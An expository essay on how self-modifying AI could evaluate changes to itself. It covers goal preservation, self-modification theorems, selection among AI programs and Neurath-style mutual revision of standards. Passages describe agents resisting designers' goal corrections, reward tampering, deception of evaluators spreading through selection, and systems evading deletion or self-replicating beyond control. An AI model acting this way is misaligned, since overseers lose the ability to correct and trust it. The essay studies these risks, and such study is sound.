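A machine that judges changes by its present goals will usually keep those goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, and that goal preservation is one of these. An agent chooses actions by how far they advance its present goals, and a future version that shares those goals will generally advance them more than one that doesn't. Changing the goals, or letting someone else change them, therefore has poor expected results when judged by the present goals.

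The argument doesn't assume that the agent is attached to its goals or afraid of losing them. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, describes a robot whose utility function rewards playing chess. If someone tried to make it play checkers as well, the robot would resist because it would then play less chess.

The step about future versions is generally true, but the same page lists exceptions. A very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a company's products. Suppose the chess robot can afford electricity for ten more games, and an advertiser offers to pay for 1,000 games' worth if the robot adopts a new goal that will make it spend half that time advertising. The robot would then play 500 games instead of ten, so the change serves its present goal. A system facing destruction might similarly accept new goals that preserve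 part of the old ones.

The claim that agents will preserve their goals is therefore a prediction about what will usually serve those goals. It also assumes that the agent plans ahead, but the puzzle program in its original form does not.

### Hibbard's proposition

Bill Hibbard gave a mathematical version of the argument in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent has a policy π that takes in the history so far and returns two things, an action and the policy to use at the next step. The value of a policy is the utility of the present history plus the discounted value of what follows:

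v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′), where π(h) = ⟨a′, π′⟩.

Here h is the history, a′ the action, π′ the next policy and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. Under its policy π*, the agent chooses the action and next policy with the highest value. Hibbard proved that the agent always chooses π* as the next policy, so it never changes its policy or utility function.

The proof is by contradiction. If π* switched to some other policy π′, then π′ would need to have a higher value than π*, and it would still have a higher value after at least one possible observation. The utility of the history up to that point is the same for both, so π′ could only have a higher value by then choosing a better action and next policy than π* does. This is impossible because π* by definition chooses the best pair available.

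One of Hibbard's three assumptions is that the discount γ is constant. If an agent's discounting changed over time, its later choices could look wrong by its present standards, and it might want to restrict them in advance. Another is that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, so it keeps its current policy when an alternative is equally good.

His other assumption is that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. Reading matters in a case of blackmail. Suppose an agent has something worth 10 by its own goals, and a blackmailer who can read its program threatens to destroy it unless the agent hands over 4. The agent would give in, since 6 is better than nothing, and the blackmailer can see that. If the agent first adopted a goal under which giving in is worse than losing everything, the blackmailer would see that the threat was useless and might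 not make it, and the agent would keep all 10. Replacing its present goal would then serve that goal better than keeping it, so the proposition would fail.

This assumption may be the hardest to satisfy in practice, since developers can read and alter the programs they run.

### Three ways to value the future

Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that goal preservation depends on exactly how an agent values its future. At each step t, their agent picks an action in the world and also picks the utility function it will have at the next step. It may pick the same one again. They defined three agents by the value Q that each gives to such a choice:

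- hedonistic: Q = E[ uₜ₊₁ + γV(π) ]
- ignorant: Q = E[ uₜ + γVₜ(π) ]
- realistic: Q = E[ uₜ + γVₜ(πₜ₊₁) ]

The hedonistic agent rates each future moment by the utility function it will have then. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function uₜ, but predicts the future as if it would keep following its present policy π even if it modifies itself. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts what its successor will do under the new policy πₜ₊₁.

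Suppose an agent's work earns 0.7 per step under its present goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent can install a replacement goal that always gives a score of 1. It finishes the current step's work whether or not it installs the replacement. After the replacement, it does no work, because nothing it does could raise the score, so each later step is worth 0 under the present goal.

An income of 0.7 a step forever is worth 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7 after discounting, and an income of 1 is worth 10.

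| Agent | Keeps its goal | Installs the replacement | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.7 + 0.9 × 7 = 7 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | Installs it |
| Ignorant | 0.7 + 0.9 × 7 = 7 | 0.7 + 0.9 × 7 = 7 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.7 + 0.9 × 7 = 7 | 0.7 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.7 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent installs the replacement because it counts the reports of 1 as real gains. The realistic agent predicts the same reports but gives them no weight, because its present goal is about work.

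The ignorant agent has the right goal but wrongly expects to go on working after the replacement, so both options seem to be worth 7. If it happens to install the replacement, it will get 0.7 by its own standard. Hibbard's rule of keeping the current policy in a tie would prevent this, but only by luck. Everitt and colleagues criticize his proposition for this reason. It shows only that some optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, which is true even of ignorant agents.

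"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves a theorem about realistic agents that covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily. If the agent starts with an optimal policy, each later policy it adopts chooses actions that are just as good by the original utility function. Choosing a successor that would act worse after some observation has a lower value now, so an optimal agent doesn't do it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code with the same behaviour.

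The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. It also doesn't rule out an agent that keeps its goal but finds a way round it. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug through which it can set its utility to 1. A realistic agent would leave its utility function alone, because its successor would stop trying to win. But without changing its goal, it might still tamper with the chess program so that it received false evidence of a win, and the reward for winning.

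### The old standard as judge of its replacement

This procedure protects bad goals just as it protects good ones. If the puzzle program had started with the goal of attempting puzzles, it would keep that goal and reject the scorer that counts solutions. The procedure cannot reveal that the original goal was wrong, because it judges every change by that goal.

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function, and they admit that this makes it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well. They add that safety against self-modification is "of little consolation if the original utility function is bad". If the designers notice a mistake in the goal and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist.

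A defender of the view can reply that the agent has no other standpoint from which to judge a change. Anything in the agent that favours a new goal is already among the considerations it acts on, so a full account of its present goals should include it. Without such a consideration, the agent has no reason to adopt the new goal. A person who gives up an ambition for their family likewise judges one aim by another they already have.

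The reply is right about what the agent can choose, but it doesn't show that the agent chooses well. Designers and users have another standpoint, from which the agent's mistake may be obvious.

An agent that judges a new belief by its present ones may reject a more accurate belief. Suppose it believes that a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and someone offers it even bets of £1 on heads. It expects to gain 80p a toss. A successor that believed the coin was fair would see no profit in betting, so the agent expects to forgo this gain if it adopts the more accurate belief. Hibbard recognised this problem and answered that an agent has to learn a better model of the world from its history, because it can't evaluate one using its existing model's forecasts. After 100 tosses with 52 heads, the agent's learning rule will correct the belief, whatever the old belief predicted. The history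 doesn't correct a goal in this way unless the designer has specified what would count as evidence about it.

Some designs do specify this. In Daniel Dewey's proposal, as described by Hibbard, an agent has several possible utility functions and gives each a probability that depends on the behaviour it observes. Suppose the puzzle program's goal is to do whatever its owner wants, and it gives a probability of 0.7 to attempts and 0.3 to solutions. Version C, with 95 attempts and 50 solutions, scores 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 50 = 81.5, and B, with 80 attempts and 70 solutions, scores 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 = 77. The owner keeps throwing away wrong answers, so the probability of attempts falls to 0.2 and that of solutions rises to 0.8. C now scores 59 and B scores 72, so the program switches to B.

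The program has corrected its view of what to count, and the correction was an improvement by its present goal. But it still assumes that the owner's wishes matter and that discarded answers are evidence of them. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning changes the utility function itself, a realistic agent will have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning, because each future lesson is a loss by its present function. To avoid this, the designer has to fix the goal as "what the owner wants" and let learning change only the estimate of what that is.

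### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorems so far concern agents that always choose the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if an agent falls slightly short of this. They defined an ε-optimizer as an agent whose choice has a value within ε of the best available. They then calculated how much value such an agent might lose, measured from step t onwards, after it had been free to modify itself up to that point. In the worst case, the expected loss can be nearly as large as

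min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) ).

The second term is the most value the agent can lose. The first term grows exponentially because of discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ when the agent looks ahead from the first step, so it can choose a chain of successors that leads to a large loss later and still be within ε of the best choice now.

With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, an agent can gain at most 10. The bound on its loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at the 23rd, about 1 at the 45th and the full 10 at the 67th. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to the bound. Each of its policies specifies the next one, and with these values the first 66 act perfectly while all the later ones do nothing useful. Discounted to the first step, the loss is less than 0.01. Raising γ to 0.99 gives the future more weight, and the bound doesn't reach its maximum, now 100, until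 step 918.

If the designers really care as little about later steps as γ implies, this loss is as small as it looks when judged from the start. But they may have included discounting only because long-range planning takes too much computation. In that case, the agent can abandon work that they cared about as much as the early work.

Tětek and colleagues also considered mistakes of knowledge, where an agent chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs, or a discount factor that is too low. For these agents, by contrast, the worst-case loss doesn't grow with time, and the ability to self-modify doesn't increase it. If the utility function is off by at most ε at each step, the agent may overrate one policy by ε/(1 − γ) and underrate a better one by the same amount, so it can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers as before. If its beliefs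 are off by 0.01 in probability at each step, the bound on its loss is about 1.65.

So a perfect optimizer with a slightly wrong goal won't move further from the right one or closer to it. That is somewhat reassuring if the original error is small, but not if the designers programmed it to count the wrong thing.

The exponential result is a worst case that may not apply to every imperfect agent, and Tětek and colleagues suggest studying agents whose errors are random. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that no one can correct it. If someone outside the agent could confirm at every step that the current version was still within ε of the best choice, the loss would stay within ε by definition. The agent has little reason to arrange such checks, because the later losses, judged from its starting point, were too small to affect its choice.

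## The view that survival supplies the standard

An agent that judges every change by its present goals can't discover that those goals are bad. Survival as a standard requires no judgement from the agent. Different versions go into use, some last and spread, and the result doesn't depend on what any version was trying to achieve.

The case for relying on survival is strongest when nobody knows which properties to measure. Selection acts on every difference that affects copying, including those a scorer misses because its designer didn't think of them. For example, bacteria evolved resistance to antibiotics without containing any definition of resistance.

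Selection can also replace one scorer with another. Suppose there are 100 copies of version B, whose scorer counts solved puzzles, and 100 of version C, whose scorer counts attempts. Customers pay one coin for each correct answer, each copy costs 60 coins a round to run, and each group grows or shrinks in proportion to its income divided by its costs. Each copy of B solves 70 puzzles a round, so B's numbers grow by a factor of 7/6 each round. Each copy of C solves 50, so C's numbers shrink by a factor of 5/6. After ten rounds there are about 467 copies of B and 16 of C. The scorer that counts solved puzzles has spread, although nobody compared the two scorers and neither had to approve the other.

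The customers in this example can recognise a correct answer. If they paid for every answer without checking, C would earn 95 coins a round and B would earn 80. After ten rounds, C would outnumber B by more than five to one.

### Campbell's inner tests

The American psychologist Donald Campbell based a theory of knowledge on this kind of process. He argued in 1960 that every real gain in knowledge depends on blind variation and selective retention. This requires a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve and reproduce the ones selected.

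A variation is "blind" if it is produced without prior knowledge that it will work, so it need not be random. Someone who tries the keys on a ring in order is searching systematically but still blindly, because the order has nothing to do with which key fits. If the person already knows which key fits, Campbell would say that this knowledge came from an earlier blind search, either their own or someone else's.

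Animals can learn that something is dangerous without dying from it. Campbell attributed this to inner tests that stand in for survival, which he called vicarious selectors. Pain stops an animal from walking on a broken leg long before the injury could kill it. Sight lets it reject a path that leads over a cliff without trying it. Natural selection shaped these tests, because animals whose tests matched the real dangers left more offspring. Campbell arranged the tests in a hierarchy that runs up through habit, memory and thought to science. Trial and error at each level takes less effort and risk than the kind it replaces. A person, for example, can try out a plan in imagination and reject it before acting on it.

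If Campbell is right, an evaluator can be fallible and replaceable without another evaluator above it. The puzzle program's scorer stands in for the customers, and if it predicts their payments badly, it will disappear along with the versions that use it.

An inner test works only in conditions like those that shaped it. For most of human history, a sweet taste was a good sign that food contained energy. Saccharin contains almost no energy, but its sweetness still tastes good, and selection will change this only if the mistake leaves people with fewer offspring. Most scorers also have no history of selection. If a designer has just written one, Campbell's theory gives no reason to trust it beyond whatever reason there is to trust the designer.

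### Storage space as a measure of intelligence

A proposal posted on LessWrong would build survival into a machine directly. Its premise, based on a theorem of Alfred Tarski's, is that no system can accurately assess itself from within, so brains and other systems that improve themselves must rely on some external measure. The proposal would define intelligence as the ability to survive instead of measuring it by correct answers. If two programs make different decisions and only one still exists afterwards, nobody can dispute the result.

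A program that has been wiped out can't learn from its mistake, so the proposal uses storage space as a substitute. Data stored in two places is more likely to exist in six months than data stored in one. The machine would have three parts:

- A generator recombines pieces of code and tries out the results.
- An "expansion unit" checks whether running a piece of code left the program with more permanent storage.
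- A recognition unit compares each new obstacle with a database of past obstacles and retrieves the code that overcame the most similar one.

The program would begin by learning to fill empty space. When it encountered a file, it would retrieve the code it had learned, and the generator would vary that code until some version deleted or moved the file. The program would run on a sealed network of second-hand servers, preferably with several such programs competing for space.

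A bigger program isn't necessarily smarter. Under the proposal it must be, because it could have grown only by overcoming more obstacles. But a program that finds a huge empty disk can fill it with duplicate records, which the design permits, and become enormous by repeating one trick. Another program might find ten ingenious ways to get past protected files and gain only a few megabytes.

The expansion unit is also an evaluator. It is a vicarious selector, but its standard, "more space is better," came from the designers and not from selection. The program may edit almost all of its own code, so it could rewrite the expansion unit to report gains that never happened. Such a program would stop spreading, and its competitors might overwrite it. Real survival would then correct the error, but only because the program had competitors.

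### The conditions for selection

Perry Metzger and Yudkowsky disagreed in January 2004, on the SL4 mailing list, about what selection requires. Metzger had written that selection was as inescapable as gravitation, and would operate as long as resources were limited and several competing actors could pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replied with a longer list of conditions, which Metzger (2004) answered line by line in *Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*. The last column of the table shows how the list applies to a single machine that has no rivals and overwrites itself with each new version.

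| Yudkowsky's condition | Metzger's answer | A single machine that overwrites itself |
|---|---|---|
| Limited resources | Accepts this | Meets it |
| Frequent death, which frees resources | Many single-celled species have no fixed lifespan and still evolve | Each old version ends, but only because its successor replaces it |
| Several competing types with heritable traits | Any change creates types that compete | Fails, because only one version exists at a time |
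| Substantial variation in those traits | A little is enough at the start | Has variation only between earlier and later versions |
| Substantial variation in reproductive success | Slight advantages compound | Fails, because each version has one successor or none |
| Correlation between traits and success | Matters less once entities design their descendants | Meets it only in that fatal changes end the line |
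| Many generations | Breeders have transformed animals in about six to twelve | Could meet it |

Metzger was right that small advantages can be enough. A version that leaves 1 per cent more copies than its rival in each generation will outnumber it by about 21,000 to one after 1,000 generations. His answer about correlation is less convincing. If traits had no connection with success, the survivors would be a random sample of the population, and traits would spread only by luck. Designers who know which traits help can strengthen the correlation, but selection still depends on it.

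Yudkowsky added that natural selection uses up the variation it feeds on. Metzger said he saw no sign of this in a world with billions of species. A theorem that the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher published in 1930 helps to settle the point. In the absence of mutation, the mean number of copies per individual rises in each generation by

variance ÷ mean.

If half the population leaves three copies each and the other half leaves two, the mean is 2.5 copies and the variance is 0.25, so the mean rises by 0.1 to 2.6 in the next generation. After ten generations the slower type has almost disappeared, and the next rise is less than 0.006. So selection by itself uses up variation, but mutation keeps supplying more, which is why there are still many species.

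Survival can only filter out fatal changes for the machine that overwrites itself. A version that solves 70 puzzles and one that solves five both pass if they keep running. A fatal change also ends the process, because there is no other machine to carry on. If one change in 100 is fatal, the machine has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting through 100 changes and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting through 500.

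The machine could turn itself into a population by making copies and letting them compete for its memory. But if it compares the copies and keeps the one it rates highest, it is using a standard again.

### Harris's model of programs that design their successors

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, studied a population of programs that design their own descendants. In the usual biological models, mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, and a population can settle into a stable mix of types. A self-designing program, however, may produce a successor that has little in common with it, and its descendants are very unlikely ever to return to an earlier design. Harris therefore represented the possible programs as an infinite tree, in which each program branches into the successors it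 might design and no path leads back to an earlier program.

Let yₘ(t) be the amount of program m in generation t. Then the amount of program n in the next generation is

yₙ(t+1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t).

Qₙₘ is the probability that m designs n. The fitness fₘ is the amount of computing resources that people allocate to m's descendants. People control f but not Q, because they can decide whether to run a program but can't determine what it will design. They might base f on how well the program does some other job, or on their own judgement after talking to it.

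Fitness need not rise in this model, though Fisher's theorem might lead us to expect it to. Suppose each program designs exactly one successor, and successive programs have fitness 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The average falls towards zero because selection can only choose among the designs that the programs produce, and here there is never an alternative to allocate the resources to.

Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the average factor by which all of a program's descendants together grow per generation. Suppose program P has fitness 3 but every one of its descendants has fitness 1, while program R has fitness 1 and descendants with fitness 2. After ten generations, one unit of P has become 3 × 1⁹ = 3 units and one unit of R has become 1 × 2⁹ = 512. Anyone who compared only P and R would have picked P. This problem is close to Wallace's worry that the most important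 ability of a new version is its ability to produce further versions. Survival tests that ability, but only after many generations.

#### What locked copies change

Harris found that the average fitness of the population converges to the upper limit of reachable fitness, f*, if such a limit exists and every program has a probability of at least η of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces more copies of itself.

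The proof compares growth rates. If η is 0.1 and f* is 2, at least a tenth of an unlocked program's offspring are locked, so the unlocked population can grow by a factor of at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 per generation. A line of locked copies with fitness 1.9 grows by a factor of 1.9 and will eventually outnumber the unlocked programs. The same reasoning applies to any fitness between 1.8 and 2, so nearly all programs end up with a fitness close to 2.

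A weaker condition is that each program has a probability of at least η of producing some offspring at least as fit as itself. This guarantees only that the long-run growth factor is at least ηf*, which is 0.2 with these numbers. The average fitness may keep rising and falling.

Under the stronger condition, almost the whole population comes to consist of locked copies, which can no longer modify themselves. The shrinking unlocked minority may keep finding better designs, but the guarantee of improvement comes from the locked copies. The condition also has to hold for every program that might ever appear, although people in the model have no control over what programs design. In practice, someone would probably have to store each version and keep running it, and this archive would be a fixed part of the setup.

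If fitness has no upper limit, locking guarantees much less. A new program may be so fit that its offspring far outnumber all the older locked copies, and most of those offspring may be failures. Average fitness can then be arbitrarily high while a large part of the population has a fitness of zero.

#### Traits that fool the evaluator

Harris distinguishes a program's fitness from its usefulness to people. Let μ(f) be the average usefulness of programs with fitness f. With locked copies and limited fitness, if μ is bounded and continuous, the population's expected usefulness converges to μ(f*), the average usefulness of the fittest programs. Some less fit programs may be more useful. If a single bad program could do unlimited harm, expected usefulness might not converge to μ(f*).

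The same model covers programs that deceive the people who allocate resources. Suppose real capability contributes up to 5 to a program's fitness and deception adds up to 3. The most capable honest program has fitness 5, and an equally capable program that is also as deceptive as possible has fitness 8. If their offspring inherit these traits unchanged, the ratio of deceptive to honest programs grows by a factor of 1.6 per generation. Starting from equal numbers, it reaches about 110 to one after ten generations. Harris proved that, with locking and limited fitness, capability and deception both converge to their maximums, provided that programs pass on the two traits independently.

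He suggests allocating resources by objective results, such as scores on automated tests, so that programs gain nothing by fooling people. They may still gain by exploiting faults in the tests. His proposal would help with the puzzle program if the automated test checked the answers, but not if it only counted them.

The model leaves out a lot, as Harris acknowledges. Its programs don't communicate, combine their code or adjust their designs to what other programs or people do. The rule for allocating resources also stays the same, so nobody learns to recognise and penalise deception. The theorem is therefore about an evaluator that rewards deception indefinitely. Because people set the fitness function, the model resembles pigeon breeding more than natural selection.

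### Would selection make AI systems selfish?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour selfish AI systems. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, sets out his argument before criticising it. Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, differential reproduction and inheritance. He argues that AI systems meet all three, since there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers copy the features of the successful ones. He expects competing companies and governments to adopt the most effective systems and hand over more and more decisions to them. He also expects these systems to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints. Altruism evolves in nature mainly among relatives or where favours are returned, and he doubts that AI systems far more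 capable than people would have either reason to be kind to us.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses the minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where no intelligent agent chooses which individuals reproduce.

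Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the clearest cases, individuals inherit from a few parents, changes are small, and nobody directs either the changes or the selection. AI development is less Darwinian because developers borrow ideas from competitors, make large changes at once, and decide which systems to release. Boudry and Friederich consider the developers' control over release the most important of these differences. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control, and they agree with Hendrycks that feral AI systems competing for resources would be very dangerous.

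Domestication does not guarantee safety, since people also breed dogs to fight. But Boudry and Friederich deny that competition between companies must make products more dangerous. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers and regulators punished crashes. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has a wider range of uses than aircraft and is harder to understand, but they reply that breeders shaped plants and animals for centuries without knowing what a gene was.

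One objection is that a selfish system might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that the objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Harris's model weakens their answer, because deception spreads in the model even though no program wants to survive. A program whose wrong answers happen to look right gets more resources, and so do its descendants. Boudry and Friederich also say that designers would have to miss the trait, or fail to act against it, over many generations. The model doesn't address this point, since the people in it never react.

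#### The biologists' reply

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 article in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, draw almost the same distinction as the philosophers. In "breeder" scenarios people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, and in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises in an open environment. They worry more than Boudry and Friederich about the shift from breeder to ecosystem scenarios. Brooks (2026), in an article also called *Evolvable AI*, describes one of their reasons. A language model might work out which abilities it needs in order to replicate and then find code that supplies them, much as bacteria can acquire resistance by taking up genes from unrelated bacteria.

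They also argue, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select for traits that help systems escape. Suppose that 100 programs in a million can evade deletion, and that each sweep deletes 99 per cent of the others. The evaders make up 0.01 per cent of the population at first, about 1 per cent after one sweep, 50 per cent after two and 99 per cent after three. The calculation assumes that some evaders already exist, and the effect lasts only if their copies inherit the ability. The biologists recommend that human control of AI reproduction be centralised and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where one of them works.

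Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that even the biologists' examples of systems that improve through repeated variation and selection are cases of domestication, because people define the benchmarks and decide at each stage what to copy.

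Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that breeding can go wrong even under human control. Breeders of complex systems can test only how the systems behave, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem, but ten million uses would produce about 100 failures. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They say this ability didn't result from evolution but could let systems pass into an ecosystem scenario.

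Boudry and Friederich seem right that Lewontin's conditions alone don't predict selfishness, and the biologists seem right that control has to be very good to keep working. Many real cases fall between their categories. When thousands of people copy and alter a freely available model, each is a breeder, but nobody controls the population. For this reason, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable thresholds so that regulators can tell when a system can evolve well enough to need controls.

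The dispute also bears on whether survival can replace judgement in a machine that redesigns itself. Boudry and Friederich expect such a machine to plan its own evolution, choosing which features to develop and which to discard. Its selection would then be at least as deliberate as a breeder's. But to plan, the machine needs a standard for comparing the results it predicts. The better it becomes at predicting them, the more changes it will reject before they can affect its survival.

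### Is "the fittest survive" an empty claim?

If "the fittest" means "those that survive", then "the fittest survive" means only that the survivors survive, which no observation could contradict. The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar complaint about Darwin's theory in the 1970s, though he withdrew it in 1978.

Philosophers of biology usually reply that fitness is a propensity, meaning a tendency that something has whether or not it shows. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks. If lightning kills one of two identical twins, the other was not fitter, only luckier. Robert Brandon developed this reply in the late 1970s, as did Susan Mills and John Beatty, who measured an organism's fitness by the number of offspring it can expect to have in its environment:

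W = Σ k · p(k),

where p(k) is the probability of having k offspring. Suppose that one version of a program has a 90 per cent chance of leaving three copies and a 10 per cent chance of leaving none, while another always leaves two. The first has a fitness of 2.7 and the second a fitness of 2, but one time in ten the less fit version is the only one left. "The fitter version will probably spread" is therefore a claim that could turn out to be false.

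Fitness depends on how the number of offspring varies between generations, as well as on the expected number. Suppose every copy of one version leaves three copies in a good year and one in a bad year, while every copy of another always leaves two. If good and bad years are equally common, both average two, but after five of each, a single copy of the first has 3⁵ = 243 descendants and a single copy of the second has 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Harris's lineage exponent accounts for this because it multiplies growth across generations. His theory also has content, since he defines fitness by the resources people allocate and then shows that fitness may fall.

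The propensity reply works for biology, but it gives less help to someone who wants survival to be the standard. Suppose the puzzle program keeps version C. If "better" means "survived", C is an improvement simply because it is still there, any other surviving version would have been one too, and a worse version could never survive. If "better" means "more likely to survive", a worse version can survive by luck, so keeping C could be a mistake, and its survival alone doesn't settle the matter. Someone has to estimate the probabilities from many trials or from knowledge of how the program works, and whoever does this is acting as an evaluator.

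### What persists and what people value

In 1967, Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA from a virus into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and the materials for making copies. They repeatedly moved a small sample to a fresh tube, leaving less time for copying as the experiment went on, which favoured molecules that copied faster. After 74 transfers, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length. Shorter molecules copied faster, and the RNA no longer needed the genes for infecting bacteria because the experimenters supplied everything required for copying.

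The same could happen to a puzzle program. If versions spread according to how fast they copy themselves, one that deletes its solver will be smaller and will copy faster, so the versions that still solve puzzles will disappear. By the survival criterion this is an improvement. Someone who wants puzzles solved can prevent it by making copying depend on correct answers, as the customers who paid only for solutions did. Whoever sets that condition has to know what "better" means, although the programs still need no definition of it. Ashby's point that an organization is good only relative to an environment and a criterion applies here, because the choice of environment determines which programs count as fit.

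Defenders of the survival standard can reply that human values came from selection. We value health, food and the company of others because ancestors who wanted these things left more descendants. On this view, when we object that a program without a solver is worthless, we are using inner tests that we acquired through selection, so we rely on survival as a standard even while rejecting it.

The reply explains where our standards came from, but it doesn't follow that we should revise them whenever they conflict with survival. People who use contraception act on desires that selection shaped and have fewer descendants as a result, but they aren't mistaken about what they want. Similarly, if a calculator's designer had learned arithmetic from a teacher who often got sums wrong, we would still check the calculator against arithmetic, not against the teacher.

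Defenders may also say that standards which ignore survival will eventually vanish, whatever anyone thinks of them. This may well be true where many machines compete without control. But it is a prediction about which standards will be in use. Someone who accepts it can still prefer a different outcome and try to bring it about, for example by controlling which machines get copied.

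## The view that every standard can be revised in turn

Nineteenth-century engineers learned to make very flat metal plates without a flat plate to copy. They took three rough plates, A, B and C, pressed them together in pairs and scraped away the high spots. Two plates are not enough, because a bulge in A can fit a hollow in B. But if hollow B also fits C, then C must bulge too, and A and C will rock when pressed together. All three pairs fit only when every plate is flat. The engineers also turned the plates to catch twists. They used each plate to find faults in the others, without treating any of them as the standard.

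A machine's standards might correct one another in the same way. The machine uses some of them to judge another, then later uses that one to judge the others. Each judgement holds some standards fixed, as Koch requires, but no standard has to stay fixed permanently. This is attractive because each of the other views leaves some mistakes in place. A fixed top level keeps whatever errors its designer made, an agent that judges by its present goals keeps bad goals, and survival favours whatever spreads. If every standard is open to revision, an error in any of them can be found.

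### Rebuilding a ship at sea

The Austrian philosopher and economist Otto Neurath supplied the best-known image of this process. In *Protocol Sentences* (1932), he compared scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it apart in dry dock. *Neurath's Ship Metaphor* (Zovko and Renić, 2024) reports that he had used the image since 1913. In his 1921 version, the sailors replace each beam as soon as they remove it, while the rest of the ship supports the work. They can eventually replace every beam, but never all at once.

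Neurath was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who held that science starts from "protocol sentences", which record what someone observed and need no checking. Neurath imagined a scholar, Kalon, who writes with both hands at once. With his left hand Kalon records that he saw nothing in the room but a table, and with his right that he saw nothing but a bird. Scientists can't keep both records, so they may have to discard even an observation. Neurath also described a sorting machine whose gears are the laws and records that scientists already accept. A bell rings if a new record contradicts them, and someone must then replace the record or rebuild the machine.

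Zovko and Renić object that Neurath's ship would sink if its crew removed a plank at sea, and that shipbuilders do such work only in dock. The objection matters for machines because engineers can usually stop a program, take it apart and compare it with something else. Neurath was writing about human knowledge as a whole, which can't be set aside for repair in this way. Making a machine do all its repairs while it runs is therefore usually the designer's choice.

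Reflective equilibrium, which the American philosopher John Rawls named in 1971, is a similar process for ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that either a principle or a judgement may be revised. Someone who believes that people must always keep their promises, but also that a doctor may miss a lunch appointment to treat an injured stranger, will probably revise the principle. A landlord who believes in treating like cases alike, but thinks it fair to turn away tenants of another religion, should revise the judgement instead. Rawls allowed for "provisional fixed points", judgements so firm that any acceptable theory has to fit them for now.

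*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* explains that a narrow equilibrium consists only of one person's judgements and the principles that systematise them. A consistent bigot could easily reach one. A wide equilibrium is harder to reach because it must also withstand rival principles and the arguments for them. The puzzle program with two scorers that judge each other has only a narrow equilibrium.

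### Using a mind to examine itself

The same approach can extend to the rules of reasoning. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asks what justifies Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest theory that fits the facts. Its success so far is a reason to trust it only if the future will resemble the past, and the evidence for that is again past experience.

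Yudkowsky thinks every assumption can be questioned. He recommends examining each principle using all of one's present reasoning, including that principle, because nothing else is available. If a principle fails, one changes it and re-examines everything with the improved set of principles.

To distinguish this from ordinary circular logic, he imagines a sheet of paper that reads "Everything on this sheet of paper is true" and "The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams". The two sentences support each other, but nothing connects the paper to any helium, so it could be right only by coincidence. By contrast, we can explain how eyes, instruments and brains came to represent the world accurately.

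A mind with bad rules may also approve of them when it judges them by those same rules. Suppose that nine draws from an urn have produced three red balls and six white ones. Pierre-Simon Laplace's standard rule puts the probability that the next ball is red at (3 + 1)/(9 + 2) = 4/11. Someone with the opposite rule, who expects the rarer colour to catch up, would put it at 7/11. If the opposite rule keeps failing, its user will still keep it, because by that rule a long run of failures is a sign that success is coming.

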